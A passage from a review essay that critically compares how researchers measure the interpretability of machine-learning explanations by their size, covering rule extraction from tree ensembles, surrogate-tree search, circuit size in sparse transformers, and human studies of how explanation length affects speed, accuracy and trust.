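The forest itself scored 0.855. The single tree's explanations were about half as long as BELLATREX's, but its predictions were clearly worse, so the averages don't settle which is the better explainer. The tree's explanations were shorter on all 24 datasets, and on three it was also at least as accurate, which makes it the better explainer for those three. One of them was a blood-donation dataset with only four features, where BELLATREX showed an average of 15 tests and the tree about 6. On sonar readings, few people would choose the tree's shorter explanations (3.7 tests to BELLATREX's 8.3), because its AUROC was 0.75 and BELLATREX's was 0.91.

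Dedja and colleagues argue that 8.62 tests spread over an average of 1.7 rules are easier to understand than a single rule with that many tests. That may be true, but they didn't test it with people. Each BELLATREX rule has about five tests, slightly more than a path in the single tree, and the reader often sees two rules. A closer comparison would limit BELLATREX to one rule per case, which its settings allow, and check how much of its lead in accuracy remained.

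Some of the other sizes depend on choices made before the experiment. SIRUS, which extracts the rules that recur most often in a forest, was set to produce ten rules. It averaged 11.83 tests, so most of those rules had a single condition. C443 always returned three trees. RuleCOSI+ produces an ordered list, and Dedja and colleagues counted only the rule that applied, or the whole list if the final default applied. Yu and colleagues also count the earlier rules, so their definition would make these explanations longer.

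The gap between BELLATREX and the single tree grew on harder tasks. When the forest predicted a number, BELLATREX showed 22.5 tests and the tree 8.6. When each case could belong to several classes at once, the figures were 63 and 15.6. An explanation with 63 tests is long, and Dedja and colleagues suggest choosing a few classes of interest and explaining only those.

### Rule extraction and size-accuracy curves

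Other methods condense the whole forest into one small set of rules. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) treat every leaf in the forest as a candidate rule. They use integer programming, which optimises over yes/no choices, to select up to a fixed number of rules that together cover each training case exactly once.

On 14 classification datasets, they extracted at most four rules from forests of 500 trees.

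| Method | Rules | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonasera and Carrizosa | 3.98 | 80% | 89.3% |
| RuleFit | 3.24 | 79% | 90.3% |
| SIRUS | 3.61 | 80% | 94.6% |
| NodeHarvest | 2.48 | 68% | 82.1% |

SIRUS did best here, with fewer rules than the new method, the same accuracy and higher fidelity. Its rules also tend to have fewer conditions, so counting conditions would probably increase its lead. Bonasera and Carrizosa respond with a second kind of fidelity, based on how much of the forest's structure the rules represent. By one such measure, their rules represented 35.5% of the trees, compared with 6.4% for SIRUS. That measure is useful for understanding how the forest works, but of little use for knowing what it will predict.

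For a single prediction, the ranking could change again. The new method's rules divide up the training cases, so one rule is normally enough to explain a decision. RuleFit gives each rule a weight and adds them up, so the reader has to check all of them. (A new case can still meet several of the new method's rules, in which case the one that covers the most training data decides, or none, in which case a default does.)

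Bonasera and Carrizosa write that researchers shouldn't judge an explainer at a single point on the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. Yet their tables use only one cap on the number of rules for classification and one for regression (predicting numbers). The regression cap was 15 rules, and the differences in error there were not statistically significant overall. They also left out FIRE, a strong competitor, because it has no fixed limit on the number of rules. That is a fair reason when the comparison uses one cap, but a full trade-off curve could have included it. More surprisingly, they left out the single tree of depth 2, which also has at most four rules.

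Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, do produce such curves. Their method can end a rule at any node of any tree in the ensemble, so it can shorten rules as well as select them. It gives each rule a weight and limits the total cost of the rules to a budget $K$:

$$\sum_{r} a_r\, z_r \le K$$

Here $z_r$ is 1 if the method selects rule $r$ and 0 if not, and $a_r$ is the amount the rule adds to the explanation's size. The user chooses how to measure size by setting $a_r$. Setting it to 1 limits the number of rules, and setting it to the rule's depth limits the number of conditions. It can also be the number of different features in the rule, which Souza and colleagues count for tree paths. Raising $K$ step by step gives a curve of accuracy against size. For one dataset of wind readings, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at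 all after that.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets with numeric outputs, using 10, 15, 20 and 25 rules, and compared it with methods including FIRE and RuleFit. Its $R^2$ was higher than that of FIRE, the strongest of these, by about 8% for ensembles of depth 3, 20% for depth 5 and 50% for depth 7. These are relative increases, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 would count as 50%. The comparison otherwise favors FIRE, because FIRE can't shorten its rules. With the same number of rules from an ensemble of depth 7, FIRE gives the reader more conditions to read and predicts less accurately.

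They also compared their rules with small models built from trees, including single trees trained to imitate the ensemble. The extracted rules predicted better on average at every size from 5 to 30 rules. Two worked examples show the size of the gain in $R^2$:

| Prediction | Single tree | Ten extracted rules | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income, from a US survey | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
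| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Writing out the income ensemble would take 32,000 rules, so ten rules that keep most of its accuracy are a large reduction. But the income tree has only four leaves, so the example compares four rules with ten. The experiments on the 25 datasets are better evidence because they match the sizes.

Those experiments match the size of whole models, but a tree still has the advantage for a single prediction. The ten rules for intensive care contain 19 conditions, and each rule that applies adds days to the average stay or subtracts days from it. For example, three rules apply to a patient on a ventilator who had no earlier non-invasive ventilation, came from outside the cardiac surgery unit, and has few diagnoses and low airway pressure. If no other rule applies, the prediction is 2.35 − 1.82 − 0.85 = −0.32 days relative to the average.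 To check this, a doctor has to confirm the five conditions in those three rules and find a failed condition in each of the other seven rules, for a total of at least 12 conditions. A tree with ten leaves could reach every prediction in three or four tests, though the predictions would be worse.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

A person choosing a surrogate tree might prefer to see the whole range of options. Suppose the best trees a program can find with 1, 2, 3 and 4 tests match the black box on 78%, 85%, 84% and 91% of cases. The tree with three tests is pointless, because the tree with two is both smaller and more faithful. The other three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available tree is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

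Proving that a tree is Pareto-optimal means ruling out every possible competitor, which takes too long for all but small problems. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, settle for a weaker guarantee. Let $F(c)$ be the fidelity of tree $c$ and $E(c)$ its score for readability. The tree is locally Pareto-optimal if no tree $c'$ improves on at least one of the two scores while meeting both of these conditions:

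$$F(c) \le F(c') \le F(c) + \delta_F \qquad\qquad E(c) \le E(c') \le E(c) + \delta_E$$

The user chooses the margins $\delta_F$ and $\delta_E$. "Local" here refers to trees with similar scores, not to a single prediction. The trees are global explanations, with fidelity measured over the whole distribution of inputs.

The method, ALPO, has two phases. The first is a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of choices and completes them at random to see how they turn out. It starts with an empty tree, fills one open position at a time with a test or a class, and scores each finished tree on both measures. It keeps every tree that no other has beaten on both. In the second phase, a SAT solver looks for a better tree within the margins around each of these trees. If it finds one, the better tree replaces the original and the check starts again. If it proves that none exists,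 the tree is locally Pareto-optimal. The first phase always has some trees available, so a user can stop the program early and still get a result.

The readability score depends on size and on which features the user prefers. With a budget of $B$ tests, a tree with $m$ tests scores

$$E = (B - m)(W + 1) + \sum_{t} w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the user's weight for the feature in test $t$, and $W$ is the largest weight. If all features have equal weights, the score falls by exactly 1 for each extra test, so it is simply a count. Joshi and colleagues say that the score puts size first and uses the features to choose between trees of the same size, but with unequal weights this isn't always true. Their aircraft example gives cloud type a weight of 1, starting position 3 and time of day 4. With a budget of five tests, a tree that tests clouds once and position once scores 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. A tree that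 tests time once and position twice scores 2 × 5 + 10 = 20, so the larger tree counts as more readable.

Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with Synplicate, an older tool that finds every Pareto-optimal trade-off if it finishes. On the two main datasets where Synplicate finished within 20 minutes, ALPO's search phase alone found 8 of the 12 Pareto-optimal points. On two others, used for rating cars and classifying yeast proteins, Synplicate returned nothing in that time. ALPO returned at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally Pareto-optimal.

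Small differences in fidelity between these trees mean little. In the aircraft example, the solver replaced a tree with a fidelity of 0.916 with an equally readable one at 0.918. The margin in that experiment implies a sample of about 435 cases, so the improvement amounts to about one case. The statistical guarantee is only that, with 90% confidence, a measured fidelity is within 0.25 of the true one. The local check also doesn't rule out a far better tree outside the margins. The experiments kept trees below six tests for most datasets, so they show the trade-off only among very small trees.

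### LIME and SHAP by the depth of a tree

LIME and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's feature attribution method, both give each feature a number, so they would be easy to compare by counting features. In *A quantitative evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Ahmed and Alpkoçak (2022) instead compared them using decision trees. They trained a neural network to sort 6,900 medical abstracts into 23 disease categories and used LIME and SHAP to score the words in each abstract. They then trained a decision tree to predict an abstract's category from these scores, and took the tree's depth as a measure of the explainer's complexity.

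The trees built from SHAP scores were slightly shallower than those built from LIME scores, by about three levels when each abstract had up to 500 scored words. They were also much more accurate, at 92% compared with 55%. Ahmed and Alpkoçak conclude that SHAP is less complex.

The depth of this tree doesn't measure how much a person reads, because someone who asks why the network put an abstract in a category sees a list of words with scores, not the tree. Suppose there are eight abstracts, each in a different category. One explainer gives each abstract a single important word, different for every abstract. A test on any word can separate only one abstract from the rest, so the tree needs a depth of 7. Another explainer scores 500 words for each abstract, and one of those words scores 1 in the first abstract, 2 in the second, and so on up to 8. A tree that tests only this word needs a depth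 of 3. The second explainer would count as simpler by tree depth, even though its explanations are 500 times as long.

The paper's own results have the same fault. In one test on 100 abstracts, the average depth at which abstracts reached a leaf fell from 9.75 to 8.14 when the number of scored words rose from 20 to 500, so longer explanations count as less complex by this measure.

The difference in accuracy also makes the depths hard to compare, since one tree gets 55% of abstracts right and another gets 92%. The 92% is also strange, because the network that the scores are supposed to explain classified only 49.8% of abstracts correctly. One possible reason is that four-fifths of the abstracts were in the network's training data, so the scores may reflect categories that the network had memorised. Whatever the reason, the experiment measures how much information about the category the scores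 retain. That could help in choosing features for a classifier, which Ahmed and Alpkoçak also tried, but it is weak evidence of how easy the explanations are to read. A direct comparison would give LIME and SHAP the same number of words and check which list predicts the network's behaviour better.

### Circuit size in language models

Researchers also use explanation size to compare the insides of language models. Here the explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task without the rest. In OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the models' weights to be zero. Each unit in such a model connects to only a few others, whereas a unit in an ordinary, dense model connects to many.

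One way to measure a model's interpretability uses 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm removes as many units as it can and holds each removed unit at its average value. The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The measure is the number of connections left in the circuit, and a smaller number means a more interpretable model.

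The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in words. Early units detect a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that record to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

This comparison meets the conditions better than most of those above. The tasks are the same, the circuits have equal loss, the models have similar overall ability, and the unit is the same throughout. The scope is one task, rather than a whole model or a single prediction, which suits the question. The factor of 16 may still be too high, for two reasons. First, the pruning algorithm finds a small circuit but doesn't prove that it is the smallest, so the factor is exaggerated if the algorithm works less well on dense models.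 Second, dense models may store a concept as a pattern across many units, which makes the circuit look large when units and their connections are counted. Counting patterns instead, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, might give a much smaller number.

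## Whether people understand smaller explanations better

Researchers who use size to measure interpretability usually argue that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, so people should understand explanations with fewer items better. Izza and colleagues, for example, treated reasons with more than seven features as too long for people to take in.

The number seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can be a group of things that a person already knows as a unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. So the number of conditions in an explanation measures the load on memory only if the reader remembers each condition separately,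 which experts are less likely to do.

The argument also assumes that readers need to remember the whole explanation. Someone who has loan tree B on paper only needs to remember their place in it. Memory matters more when they have to compare several branches, as in a search for a counterfactual, or use the tree when they can no longer see it.

A longer explanation takes longer to read, so size could matter even if memory isn't the reason. Experiments have tested how much size matters and for which tasks.

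### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out which kinds of complexity make a rule set harder to use. They invented aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In three experiments, a computer had supposedly learned what each alien likes to eat in different situations. In the other three, it had learned which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and every question concerned a new alien. Participants had three tasks:

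- Simulation: choose a food or drug that fits the rules.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether a change to one fact about the alien would alter the answer.

In each domain, one experiment varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, and whether these were named or written out in full each time. The last experiment varied how many times each condition appeared (from 2 to 5).

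Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, and kept 367. They dropped everyone who failed to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly, along with six people who took more than five minutes on a question. The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

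| Change | Medicine | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2* | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4* | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0* | 5.9* |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0* | −7.9* |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Lage and colleagues write that explanation length significantly affected time only in the recipe domain, but their p-values show a significant effect only in the medical domain. The p-value for the number of lines is 0.00001 in medicine and 0.003 in recipes, and the threshold after correcting for all 66 tests is about 0.0008.

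Each new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants could skip most of the lines but needed every concept to reach the answer. In the terms used above for trees and rules, an extra line mainly increased the size of the model, while an extra concept increased how much a person had to read for one prediction. The result suggests that explanation size matters more than model size, although the experiments weren't designed to compare the two.

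People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when explanations used named concepts instead of spelling out the conditions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time. Suppose a bank defined "stretched" as having an income below 50 and debts above 10. Its second refusal rule would then have one condition instead of two, so it would score better on a count of conditions, but the experiments suggest that people would take longer to use it.

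This may be because the names meant nothing to them. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, report an earlier round of the same research, in which one rule defined "windy" as an alien coughing or checking the news. People can use "CIA" to remember three letters because they already know it, but participants had to learn this meaning of "windy" on the spot. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. Their six-second figure is best read as the extra time needed to learn an arbitrary definition. Using a familiar one could add much less.

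Repeated conditions had no significant effect on how long people took. Narayanan and colleagues, who tested only verification, had also found that repetition mattered much less than lines or new concepts. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers have therefore put too much effort into reducing the overlap between rules, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do. But the experiment doesn't show whether overlap confuses people, because rules can repeat a condition without overlapping. For example, the rules "income below 50 and debt above 10" and "income below 50 and debt at most 10" share a condition but never apply to the same applicant.

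No form of complexity significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people with harder explanations took longer instead of making more mistakes. The practice questions must also have removed many people who would have struggled. So a ten-line rule set slows careful readers who can already do the task, but doesn't make them less accurate. People who haven't been screened this way, such as a bank's customers, might do worse.

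The task made more difference than the length of the explanation. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 seconds longer than simulation questions in the recipe domain and 21 seconds longer in medicine, while eight extra lines added only 8 or 9 seconds. The odds of a correct answer were about 80% lower for counterfactual questions.

### How far down the tree people have to read

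In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and insects, a subject that all participants knew something about. Of the 69 researchers, staff and students who took part, 52 answered all 98 survey questions, and the rest did only the classification task.

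Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node, and the question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. For an applicant with a past default, the question "what will the bank decide?" has a depth of 2 in loan tree A and 1 in tree B.

Question depth had the strongest effect. When people classified an animal, greater depth significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people down, except on trivial questions, where the answer was near the root and the rest of the tree hardly mattered. This supports measuring the path for a single prediction instead of the whole tree.

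The number of leaves was better at predicting how people rated a tree as a whole. Over 11 trees, its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for depth. Piltaver and colleagues propose two new measures that add up quantities over all the paths in a tree. With equal weights, their correlations were 0.74 and 0.90, both lower than for the number of leaves. These correlations come from small trees, none of which people rated as difficult on average, and may not hold for trees with hundreds of leaves.

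Some of the largest effects came from things that size doesn't measure. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one is much easier to understand:

| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Diagram over plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves over 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over meaningless ones | 1.54 |
| Ordered layout over random layout | 0.56 |
| Depth 2 against depth 4, both with 9 leaves | 0.15 |

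Drawing the tree as a diagram helped more than removing six leaves. People took longer and made more mistakes when checking a negated statement against a tree than when checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than depth, leaves or branches. However, every size measure counts "no past default" the same as "past default".

As in the alien experiments, the structure of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, although accuracy tended to fall with depth in all but the easiest task. Accuracy varied much more between tasks. Participants were right 97.6% of the time when classifying animals, 87.7% when saying which features would need to change to move an animal into another class, and 72.8% when finding an unusual property of a class, such as flightlessness in birds. On this last task, data mining experts scored 89% and students 64%.

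*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) found that model size did affect accuracy. Huysmans and colleagues asked business students to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, the students took longer, made more mistakes and felt less confident, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. None of them had used these kinds of model before, which may be why size affected their accuracy but hardly affected that of Piltaver's participants.

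Decision tables came out best in the same experiment. A table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each, and in the version that did best, exactly one entry applies to any case. A full table for the loan function, with yes/no columns for past default, income below 50 and debt above 10, has eight rows, while tree B has four leaves. A larger explanation may therefore be easier to use than a smaller one if its format is more convenient, so size counts are more reliable for comparing two trees than for comparing a tree with a table.

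Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that Huysmans and colleagues don't report what the students knew about the subject of the models. Larger models may have been harder partly because the students lacked background knowledge.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People who can work out what a model will predict might still not notice when the prediction is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each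 apartment. For ordinary apartments, the two versions' rounded predictions were also identical, so only how the model was presented could explain differences between the groups.

In the first experiment, participants looked at each apartment and guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, which fits the argument from memory. People who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups, so for this task, showing a large model's weights seemed to help less than giving no explanation.

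Better simulation didn't lead to better decisions. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model, but those with the small visible model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the large black box. The small-model group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

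To test whether people could catch mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they predicted far too high a price. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people with a black box. The paper reports this difference for the visibility of the weights, not for the number of features, so the experiment gives no reason to think a smaller model helps people catch mistakes.

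This probably happened because people with more to read overlooked the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the apartments' prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch bad decisions may do better to flag unusual applicants than to shorten the explanation.

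### When longer explanations do better

Allahyari and Lavesson asked students in 2011 which of two models they found more understandable. Fürnkranz et al. and Lage et al. cite the study as evidence that people can find larger models more interpretable, but Piltaver et al. cite it as evidence that understandability falls as complexity rises. Both interpretations could be partly right, since the models came from two datasets, one about labour agreements and one about contact lenses, and the students probably knew much more about the first. The study measured the students' opinions and didn't test whether they could use the models.

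Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. For example, a model that grants every loan is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation of good lending.

A longer rule might be more plausible because it gives a fuller picture of what it covers. For example, an algorithm learned two rules for poisonous mushrooms. One classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and the second covers 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones. The short rule is quicker to apply, but it describes only the smell. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but mentioning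 only the trunk leaves out most of what an elephant looks like.

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, usually a shorter and a longer one, and asked which was more plausible. The rules were about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. They collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people across five experiments, but only two of the experiments related the judgements to rule length. They found a weak preference for longer rules in two of the four subjects and no preference for shorter rules in any.

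This is good evidence against the assumption that people like short explanations best. It doesn't show that people understand long ones better, because participants didn't have to apply the rules, and the researchers chose topics in which participants couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was true. The preference may even be a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect it with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that it implies. If that is the cause, a bank could make its refusals more convincing by adding conditions that played no part in them.

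Longer explanations also got better ratings in an experiment at Cardiff University. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) asked 57 psychology students to predict how an AI would classify wines by region. Three groups received a surrogate tree with a depth of 1, 2 or 3, and a control group received no tree. Participants classified 60 wines with feedback and another 60 without feedback. The groups with trees then did a final round without them.

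All three groups with trees were more accurate than the control group, and their accuracy was very similar. Those with the deepest tree took about three times as long over each decision as those with the shallowest, yet they rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it higher. People with trees of depth 1 or 2 generally trusted the AI less than people who had seen no tree.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ratings that deeper trees make the AI more interpretable. But their score for understanding averages the answers to seven questions, three of which ask how accurate, complete and detailed the tree is. A deeper tree is more detailed by definition, so it should score higher on at least one of these even if the reader understands nothing more. The researchers also used depth to vary the fidelity of the trees, so people may have trusted deeper trees more because they matched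 the AI more closely, not because they were longer. With only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

Freitas raised a different objection in 2014, that measuring size leaves out what a model means to its reader. If loan tree B granted loans to people with debts above 10 and refused those with smaller debts, it would have the same number of nodes and the same depth, but most readers would find it baffling. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe work by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts were more willing to accept rules whose features point in the expected direction. People in Piltaver's survey preferred meaningful names, which also supports Freitas, since changing the names doesn't change any of the counts.

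### Liking, trusting, using and correcting

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from comparing different outcomes. The table shows which explanations did better on each outcome. A dash means that the study didn't measure that outcome or didn't test whether size affected it.

| Study | Correct answers | Speed | Ratings and preferences | Trust or reliance | Catching mistakes |
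|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | No clear effect | Smaller | Smaller | – | – |
| Piltaver and colleagues | No clear effect | Smaller | Smaller | – | – |
| *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller (confidence) | – | – |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Smaller, if the weights are visible | – | – | No clear effect | No benefit found |
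| Zhang and colleagues | No clear effect | Smaller | Larger | Larger | – |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | – | – | Larger or no preference | – | – |

Every study that measured speed found that people were faster with smaller explanations. Ratings and preferences favored smaller explanations in some studies and larger ones in others, perhaps because the studies asked people to judge different things. Lage and colleagues asked how easy an explanation was to use, right after a task that paid the same however long it took. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule seemed more likely to be true, which gives people no reason to prefer the rule that is quicker to use.

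People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people's preferences among explanations don't match how well they can predict the model. Their own experiment compared kinds of explanation, not sizes, with 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays. Written explanations made participants rely too much on the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, an explanation full of correct medical facts made them more likely to accept it.

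Trust can do harm as well as good. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical software, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely too much on the software. Short explanations, or none, avoided this overreliance but reduced trust. On that evidence, a hospital that chose the explanation its doctors trusted most could end up with more missed errors.

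Two experiments from 2026 also show a difference between how much people like an explanation and how well they understand it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared an equation for judging loans and fraud with three simplified rules. On both datasets, people rated all three rules as easier to understand than the equation. But when asked how a given feature would affect the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time with every form. The question was so easy that a simpler form had little room to do better.

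Preferences also depended on the reader's profession. People in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of their assessments and rules based on points in 29%. Among AI researchers, the figures were 18% and 72%, so no single count of parts could match both groups' rankings.

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted a model's output with and without an explanation. Rules from a decision tree raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 78.7% on a mushroom dataset and from 63.9% to 74.8% on a wine dataset. Lists of weights did not improve it significantly. The complexity of the explanations also had no significant effect, so in this experiment the type of explanation mattered more than its size. Size may still have an effect, and the paper suggests that rules worked well on the mushroom data partly because that tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

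Comparing results across experiments is difficult because researchers seldom report how complex their tasks were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found this information in only one of the studies it tabulated. Researchers who classify complexity may count four variables as low, eight as medium and twelve as high, but medical datasets can have hundreds. Earlier work cited in the survey found that people rely more on an AI's advice as the number of variables grows. If so, an explanation could seem to increase trust when the harder task is the real cause.

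### AI agents as test subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, whereas a language model could answer questions about thousands of explanations in an afternoon. But the model's mistakes could stand in for human ones only if people and the model found the same explanations hard. They may not, because a list of eight conditions may strain a person's memory but is no trouble for a model that can take in a whole book at once. Researchers would need to check by giving both the same questions.

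*How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that size can be an unreliable guide to difficulty even for AI. AI agents tried to recover decision rules, and the depth of a rule's tree didn't fully capture how complex the rule was. The researchers therefore added another measure, the highest accuracy that any single-feature rule can reach on the same cases. This measure correlated strongly with how well every agent recovered the rules.

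The loan trees show how the new measure differs from depth. Half of applicants again have a past default, half have incomes below 50 and half have debts above 10, all independently. A rule that looks only at past defaults would make the right decision for 87.5% of them. If a bank instead refused anyone who had either a past default or high debts but not both, no rule with one feature would be right more than half the time. The new measure therefore rates the tree for this policy as more complex than loan tree B, even though it needs a depth of only 2 rather than 3.

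The researchers call their measure an imperfect proxy, since two rules can differ in complexity even if a single feature approximates them equally well. The correlations were also measured on agents, not people, and the agents had to work out a hidden rule, which is a different task from reading one. If a bank gives an applicant the shallower tree, the applicant doesn't have to work out the rule and can follow it with just two tests.
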